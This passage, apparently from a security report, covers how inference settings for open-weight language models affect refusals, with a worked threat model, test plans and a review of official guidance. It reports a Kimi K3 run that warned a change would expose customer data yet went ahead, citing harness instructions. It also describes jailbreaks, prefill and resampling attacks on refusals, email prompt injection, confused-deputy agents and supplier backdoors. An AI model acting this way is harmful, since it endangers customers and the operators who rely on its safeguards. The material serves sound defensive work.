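Temperature probably doesn't explain GLM-5.3's result with Codex, since three other harnesses also left the temperature to the server and had much lower rates. A likelier cause is Codex's instruction to keep going until the task is finished. In one Codex run, Kimi K3's output included a warning that a change would expose customers' data and the option of stopping, but then cited the harness's instructions as the reason to continue. The harnesses also differ in their tools and reasoning settings, however, so the study doesn't isolate a single cause. Feng and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning on Claude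 Opus 4.8 either. It caused harm in 27% of runs without reasoning and 23% with it, but the temperature had changed too.

Across all combinations of model and harness, harm appeared on 46.0% of tasks with one run per task and on 55.0% with four. A tester who ran each task once would therefore have missed about one in six of the failures that appeared in four runs.

### What developers publish with the weights

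When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it also published a study of the worst an attacker could do with it. OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version fell below its threshold for high risk. In the model card, the document that describes a model to its users, OpenAI warned that some companies would need to add safeguards to match those around its hosted models. The study estimates what a malicious operator could gain by retraining the model, so honest operators who quantize it or change its template need a different kind of test.

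The card for a leading 2026 model gives operators less information about safety. *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model and lists results on more than 40 capability benchmarks. Moonshot ran them all at maximum reasoning effort and a temperature of 1.0, with a top-p of 0.95 for single-step tasks and 1.0 for agent tasks. The card has no safety results for K3 and doesn't mention any safeguards for operators to add, though Moonshot also publishes a longer report on the model.

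The card's notes cite refusals as an explanation for competitors' scores. On Moonshot's coding benchmark, which includes some security tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of 80 tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused one, and 13 of its tasks were sent to another model. The card gives no matching figure for K3.

Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards and published it in that format. Operators who load the original files therefore avoid a common mismatch, because they run the weights at the precision Moonshot intended. They can still depart from Moonshot's configuration in other ways. K3 has three effort levels, and the benchmark scores cover only the highest. It also needs its earlier reasoning sent back with each new message, but some chat software discards that reasoning.

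Operators may also use different hardware from the testers. Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December with results on coding and agent benchmarks. Operators can serve Ergo with vLLM or SGLang, but Amazon optimised it for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). An operator with Nvidia GPUs would have to check whether test results from Amazon's chips still hold.

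### What government testers do

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports its test settings in unusual detail. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, using the temperature, top-p, context length, system prompt and reasoning level that Z.ai recommends. It chose the 8-bit version over the 16-bit one because Z.ai appears to serve 8-bit weights.

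This is a sensible baseline, and a useful one because Z.ai had reported no results of its own for safeguards or resistance to hijacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits.

CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a maths test. Matching scores are good evidence that the engine works and that 8-bit weights haven't damaged the model's abilities. They are weaker evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests, so an operator who converts GLM-5.2 to 4 bits shouldn't rely on these two tests alone.

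The assessment also shows that prompts affect scores. CAISI used a response format that Z.ai recommends for maths problems, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as a self-hosting operator would run it by default, and tested the closed models' safeguards with their filters on. The comparison therefore reflects what users of each model would encounter rather than how well developers trained the weights to refuse. CAISI warns that tests through a hosted service could give different results, especially for safeguards. It also treats its results as a lower limit on misuse, since it didn't test versions with the refusals removed.

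*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only selected cybersecurity tests because of how the model was hosted. UK AISI and CAISI first published it on 23 July, when Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the initial tests can't have covered a copy that an operator downloaded. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

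K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. At that rate, a tester who ran the test only once would have a 90% chance of missing this capability.

| Publication | Sampling | Precision | Safety tests | Added filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's card for Kimi K3 | Temperature 1.0; top-p 0.95 or 1.0 | 4-bit weights | None | None mentioned |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's recommended values | 8-bit weights | Refusals, jailbreaks and agent hijacking | None |
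| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Not stated | Not stated | Whether safeguards stopped cyber tasks | Not stated |

### The same model at different hosts

Some hosts run the same open-weight model better than others. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, users kept reporting benchmark scores that didn't match Moonshot's. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these mismatches came from wrong sampling values. Moonshot then enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service whenever the model reasons. Afterward, it found that its service and a third-party host differed markedly on another benchmark, and it found in further tests that such differences were widespread.

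Moonshot's explanation is plausible, although the company sells access to its models and so benefits if customers distrust other hosts. Engine developers have found similar problems. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends copies of Kimi K2 with chat templates updated after a particular change, because they work best with vLLM. Two operators with identical weights and engines could therefore get different tool calls because one downloaded the model earlier.

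Moonshot has published six checks for hosts. One confirms that the host enforces the right sampling values. The others cover image reading, visual reasoning, long maths answers, tool calls and programming. The maths check is included partly because long answers expose cache faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. None of the six measures refusals, so a host could pass them all while serving a model that has become easier to misuse.

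Customers can also compare a host's model with a trusted copy of the weights. They send the same prompts to both, collect several replies to each prompt, and test whether the two sets of replies could come from the same probability distribution. The test needs no judge model, and it can reveal an undisclosed change such as heavier quantization. But the replies may differ only in wording, and a match on ordinary prompts doesn't show that refusals match.

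Comparing refusals directly takes more prompts than one might expect. If the true refusal rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts needed at each host is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

A customer would need about 430 prompts at each host to have an 80% chance, at the usual 5% significance level, of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%. A customer who tries 20 harmful prompts would notice only a very large difference.

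### The case for fixed settings

Testers have good reasons to fix their settings. Deniz and colleagues wanted a fair and reproducible comparison, and if each model ran at a different temperature, a reader couldn't tell whether a gap between two models came from training or from sampling. Fixed settings also limit running time. Feng and colleagues' tests took about 4,763 hours, an average of 93 hours for each pairing of a model with a harness. Repeating them at a second temperature would roughly double the total.

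Testing every model with the same settings isn't necessarily neutral. A tester might set the temperature to 0 for all of them, but Moonshot doesn't allow that value for a reasoning Kimi model on its own service. Following each developer's recommendations avoids this problem but loses the uniform comparison. Neither approach covers operators who use other settings.

Testers could keep the standard configuration for ranking models and add a handful of others that operators commonly use. The usual defence of fixed settings is weaker against this proposal. Simple refusal tests would need little extra compute, since six configurations, each with 500 prompts and replies of up to 2,048 tokens, would produce at most about 6 million tokens. V3AST-Bench, an agent test, used about 176 million tokens, including input, for an average pairing of model and harness. Agent tests take too much compute to repeat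 in full, but a tester could rerun a sample of the tasks.

Testing more configurations also makes it easier to mistake noise for a real weakness. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests under all six configurations, and a tester measures each with 200 prompts. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the six scores will average about 93% by chance. A tester who finds that one configuration looks worse should retest it before reporting that the setting weakens refusals.

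## What should a threat model for an open-weight deployment contain?

A threat model for an open-weight deployment should identify what the operator wants to protect, who might attack it, and where data or control passes from one party to another. It also needs an entry for each setting, covering who can change it, what a bad value could do, how to test it, and which safeguard applies. The operator can shorten that list by letting users change fewer settings.

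As an example, an invented company with 500 staff runs a 70-billion-parameter chat model with vLLM on its own GPUs. A third party, the converter, reduced the weights to 4 bits and published them with a chat template. Most staff use a chat application, but 20 programmers have keys that let them send requests from their own scripts. The model can search company documents, look up customer records and open support tickets. A schema forces each ticket into a form that the ticketing system can read. Prefix caching is on, and everyone shares one cache.

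### What the company needs to protect

The most valuable assets the model can access are the customer records, the documents staff paste into prompts, and the keys the tools use. The company also needs its tickets to be accurate and its server to stay available.

Refusals by the company's model do little to keep harmful text from staff, who can get it from an uncensored model at home. The company needs refusals mainly to keep such text out of its own systems, and shouldn't rely on them to protect customer records.

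The threat model should also cover logs. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with six other agencies, recommends recording inputs, outputs and intermediate states. Those logs will contain every prompt that a separate cache hides from colleagues, so the company has to decide who may read them.

### Who might attack it

At this company, a malicious operator would be a rogue administrator or an intruder who has taken over the server. No inference setting stops someone with that much control. Ordinary security measures help more, such as requiring two people to approve a change and sending an alert when a configuration file changes unexpectedly.

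A malicious user could be any of the 500 staff or someone with a stolen key. The 20 programmers need the closest attention because they can set request fields that the chat application doesn't show.

The converter and the original developer are both possible malicious suppliers. So is anyone who wrote tool software that the company installed without checking.

The most likely source of problems is probably an honest operator, such as an administrator who switches the KV cache to 8 bits so that more people can use the server.

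A customer who hides a prompt injection in an email doesn't fit neatly into these four positions. The customer never contacts the server and can't set any field, but the model may follow the injected instructions with the access of whichever employee asks for a summary of the email.

### Where data and control change hands

The company can find these points by following the files from their source and a request through the system:

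1. The developer's weights and template pass through the converter, who can alter either.
2. vLLM's maintainers provide the engine and its default values, which may change with an update.
3. Staff send text to the chat application. Programmers send whole requests, including settings.
4. A proxy passes approved requests to the engine. Anyone who can reach the engine's port directly avoids the proxy's checks.
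5. The shared cache lets one employee's prompt affect how quickly another employee gets a reply.
6. The model writes a tool call as text, and other software turns it into an action.
7. Tool results enter the prompt, along with any instructions hidden in them.
8. Finished tickets enter the ticketing system. The schema guarantees their form but not their content.

The ticketing system therefore has to treat each ticket as untrusted text, even when it fits the schema perfectly.

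### The settings, one by one

| Setting | Who can change it | What could fail | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight format | The converter, then the company | Refusals drop, or planted behaviour appears | Compare refusals with the developer's 16-bit weights | Convert the developer's weights in-house |
| KV cache format | The company, at launch | Refusals drop while replies stay fluent | Send the same harmful prompts with a 16-bit cache | Keep 16 bits unless refusals hold |
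| Speculative decoding | The company, at launch | A lossy version weakens refusals | Compare refusals with it on and off | Use only the exact version |
| Chat template | The converter; users, if the server trusts templates in requests | Hidden instructions reach the model | Compare every line with the developer's copy | Lock one reviewed copy |
| System prompt | The company; programmers, in their own requests | The model makes worse security decisions | Rerun refusal and tool tests after each edit | Insert it at the proxy |
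| Reasoning mode | Users, through template variables | Refusals rise or fall | Test every mode that users can choose | Fix one mode at the proxy |
| Sampling values and token biases | Users | Repeated tries get past refusals | Draw ten replies per prompt at the highest temperature allowed | Overwrite the values and watch for repeated refusals |
| Prefill | Users | The model continues a harmful opening | Check that every route rejects one | Reject prefills and close the completion route |
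| Schema | Users | It carries a harmful request or leaves no room to refuse | Send harmful requests under each approved schema | Let users pick approved schemas by name |
| Prefix cache | The company, at launch; users, through the cache salt | One employee learns what another sent | Time the same long document from two accounts | Set a different salt for each user at the proxy |
| Reply length and number of replies | Users | One user ties up the GPUs | Ask for more than the limit | Cap both, and each user's total |
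| Tool permissions | The company | Text in a document triggers an action | Plant a harmless instruction in a test document | Give each tool the least access it needs |
| Network routes | The company | Callers bypass the key or the proxy | Try every route without a key | Open only the proxy's port |

**Request allowlist.** The proxy should build a new request from the few fields the company accepts, such as the messages and the name of a schema, and fill in everything else itself. Deleting known dangerous fields is weaker, because the next vLLM release may add a dangerous field that isn't on the list. The proxy also has to check the role on each message, or a programmer could add a system message that contradicts the company's own.

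The company should start vLLM with a chat template that someone has read instead of the one in the download. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* found that more than 2,500 accounts owned the GGUF files it counted on Hugging Face in January 2026, so few operators will know much about the person who packaged their copy.

**Separate caches.** With 500 staff, the cost of separate caches is mostly memory. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, and for every token each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes

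2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

A system prompt of 2,000 tokens then takes about 0.66 gigabytes per user, or about 26 gigabytes for 40 active users and 330 gigabytes for all 500. The server would have to drop idle users' copies, so users returning after a break would wait about a second longer for their first reply. Giving each department one salt would save memory, but close colleagues are the most likely to have a copy of the document they want to check for, so a salt for each user seems worth the delay.

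Filters should run outside the model, as separate programs that no request can switch off. One should read the message and the schema together, and another should read the finished reply and the details of each tool call. If the server streams a reply before the second filter checks it, the employee may read harmful text before the filter can block it. The company therefore has to accept a delay or check the reply in pieces.

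**Least privilege for tools.** The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from five countries wrote together, gives a hypothetical example. An organisation lets a purchasing agent use its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool gains all of the agent's access, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account did everything. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them.

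To avoid this, the company's record lookup should run with the permissions of the employee who asked and check those permissions on every call. July guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommends human approval for high-impact actions.

The joint guidance goes further and says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the company shouldn't connect its customer records at all. An exception seems reasonable for a tool that fetches one record for an employee who could already open it, but not for a tool that can search the whole database.

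### How many combinations to test

Testing each setting alone would miss failures that occur only when two settings are combined. For example, a 4-bit model might keep refusing harmful requests until a schema blocks its usual refusal wording. But ten settings with three values each have 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. To test each combination on 500 harmful prompts, the company would need about 29.5 million replies.

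Pairwise testing, the technique that Zine and colleagues used, needs far fewer runs because each run tests many pairs of values at once. If the company has fixed six of the ten settings, the remaining four have 81 combinations, but nine runs are enough to cover every pair of values.

| Run | Weights | KV cache | Temperature | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Converter's 4-bit | 16-bit | 0 | Free text |
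| 2 | Converter's 4-bit | FP8, more precise | 0.7 | Ticket schema |
| 3 | Converter's 4-bit | FP8, less precise | 1 | Report schema |
| 4 | Own 4-bit | 16-bit | 0.7 | Report schema |
| 5 | Own 4-bit | FP8, more precise | 1 | Free text |
| 6 | Own 4-bit | FP8, less precise | 0 | Ticket schema |
| 7 | Own 8-bit | 16-bit | 1 | Ticket schema |
| 8 | Own 8-bit | FP8, more precise | 0 | Report schema |
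| 9 | Own 8-bit | FP8, less precise | 0.7 | Free text |

For any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs appears exactly once. No shorter plan could cover every pair, since two settings with three values each have nine pairs.

The same table can produce a plan for all ten settings. Each setting gets a different two-digit label that uses only the digits 1 to 4. In the first nine runs, each setting follows the table column given by its first digit, taking its first, second or third value in the runs where that column has its first, second or third value. In the next nine runs, it follows the column given by its second digit. Any two settings differ in at least one digit, so they follow different columns in at least one set of nine runs, and all nine pairs of their values appear there. The plan takes 18 runs, or 9,000 replies at 500 prompts per run, and can handle up to 16 settings.

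Real settings also restrict one another. For instance, top-p has no effect at a temperature of 0, so varying it there wastes a run. Zine and colleagues collected such rules from documentation, source code and trial runs. They then used two existing programs, YASA and ICPL, to choose samples containing only valid combinations of settings.

Both plans can miss a failure that needs three values at once. Suppose refusals collapse only when the converter's 4-bit weights, the less precise FP8 cache and the ticket schema are used together. The nine-run plan tests each pair of those values, but never all three in the same run. Any three settings have 27 combinations of values, and the longer plan's 18 runs can include at most 18 of them, so it misses at least a third. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 27 runs, and usually more.

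Accidental failures that need exactly three settings may be uncommon, although nobody seems to have measured this for refusals. A malicious supplier could create such a failure deliberately, so a pairwise plan is better evidence about accidents than about backdoors. The company should always add a run with the exact configuration it intends to deploy, and a few with values an attacker would choose. Testing covers only the values included, so if the proxy lets users set a temperature of 2, that must be one of the three temperatures in the plan.

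When refusals drop in a run, the company still has to find the cause. It can repeat the run, returning one setting to its usual value each time, and see which change brings the refusals back.

Retesting after a small change takes fewer runs. If one of the ten settings gets a new value, three runs will pair that value with every value of the other nine settings. The first run sets all nine to their first value, the second run to their second and the third run to their third. A new model, engine version or type of GPU could affect everything, so the company should repeat the full plan. The NSA recommends a full evaluation before redeploying an updated model, and it makes sense to do the same for an updated engine.

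### What current guidance covers

Official and industry guidance covers the company's tools, suppliers and network much better than its inference settings.

The agencies' advice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* fits this company best, because it addresses organisations that run someone else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. It tells them to keep configurations under version control, watch for unauthorised changes to settings, require authentication for every exposed interface and test the model after modifying it. But it does not mention sampling, chat templates, caches or quantization. A company that followed the advice would notice a change to the cache format, but wouldn't learn from it that the change could affect refusals.

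OWASP, an open community of security specialists, publishes the best-known list of risks for applications built on language models. The latest edition, dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026), begins with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, or giving a system more power to act than it needs, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Several categories apply to inference settings, though none is named after one. "Unbounded consumption" covers a missing limit on reply length, and "hidden context exposure" could cover a user reconstructing the system prompt from the cache.

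OWASP's contributors also checked their ranking against real incidents for the first time. Invicti, a security company, says the collection contained 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 with enough detail to classify. This is better than relying on opinion alone, but people report software flaws to those databases, and a company whose model refuses less after quantization has no obvious flaw to report. The ranking is therefore probably a poor guide to how common such failures are.

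MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the methods attackers use against AI systems and the defences against them. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than ten new mitigations. They also describe a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones, which could help a small security team decide where to start. ATLAS is organised by what attackers do, so the company can check its list of attacks against it but has to work out which settings each attack depends on. New versions now come out monthly, so the threat model should record which version the company used.

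NIST, the US standards agency, may eventually publish something closer to the table of settings. It keeps a large catalogue of security controls, and NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts this catalogue to one type of system, including by setting particular values. The planned AI overlays will cover "model weights and configuration settings", among other components, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST renamed that project in October 2026 to follow an executive order, and the overlay for language-model assistants was still only a proposed use case at that point. The only outline NIST (2026) has released covers predictive AI, such as systems that screen job applications.

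RAND, a research organisation, publishes a security tool with 19 deployment controls for model weights, none of which mentions an inference setting. Sixteen of the controls list model theft among the threats they address. Theft hardly matters when anyone can download the same weights, so this company can skip much of the advice on encryption and guarded rooms. It still needs regular patching and the controls that protect the weights from tampering, such as hashes and digital signatures.

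In NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, agencies from eight countries address the converter's role. They recommend threat modelling and an AI bill of materials, which lists everything that went into a system. They also warn that someone can hide malicious code in a model package or in the code that prepares the model's input. That warning doesn't cover a template that adds hidden instructions but contains no malicious code.

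Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Converting a model to 4 bits or changing its template uses a tiny fraction of that, so neither would normally make a company a provider, even if the change removed most of the model's refusals. The EU's AI Act also exempts developers from some documentation duties when they release a model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. An operator may therefore have no legal right to the information it needs for a threat model.

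### Who is responsible for what

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* tells operators to require a threat model from the model's main developer. An operator buying a product can do this, but a company that downloads free weights usually has no contract with the developer and so can't require one.

In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to treat "open source" AI differently from other open-source software because the AI licences don't require enough transparency to judge whether a model is trustworthy, CyberScoop reports. For example, developers can keep their training data private, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026).

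The table shows what each party is best placed to provide, and what the company can do without it.

| Party | What it should provide | What the company can do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Refusal rates at common precisions and settings; a signed template | Measure refusals itself, starting from the original weights |
| Converter | A signed record of the source weights, tool and settings | Make its own conversion |
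| Engine maintainer | Safe defaults; a warning beside each field that can affect refusals; notice of changes | Set every value explicitly and test before each upgrade |
| Host, if the company rents | The precision, template and engine version in use; separate caches; prompt notice of a breach | Compare replies with a trusted copy, or change host |

The engine maintainer could probably help the most people for the least effort, because one sentence in vLLM's documentation about how a prefill can affect refusals would reach far more operators than any single company's threat model. But the maintainer can't choose one setting that suits everyone, because a researcher on a laptop may need the same prefill that this company blocks.

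The company has to do the rest itself, because only it knows who its users are, what its tools can reach and how much it relies on refusals. It should name one person who owns the threat model and has the authority to stop a change that hasn't passed its tests. If the company rented a server, the host would take on some of the work, and the contract should then specify who tests refusals after an update, since each side may otherwise assume that the other does it.

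### What the company cannot remove

Some risks remain however carefully the company configures its server:

- Other people can still run the same model without refusals.
- Some jailbreaks and hidden instructions will work, because training and filters reduce their success without ending it.
- An employee can misuse records that their job allows them to see.
- The engine will contain flaws that nobody has reported yet.
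- A dishonest developer may have planted a backdoor whose trigger no test will happen to include.

The company can't rule out such a backdoor, but it can limit the damage by restricting the model's tools on the assumption that the model will one day make the most harmful call they allow. A backdoor that activates overnight could expose every customer if the lookup tool can search the whole database, but only 50 if the tool returns one record at a time and stops after 50 in a day.
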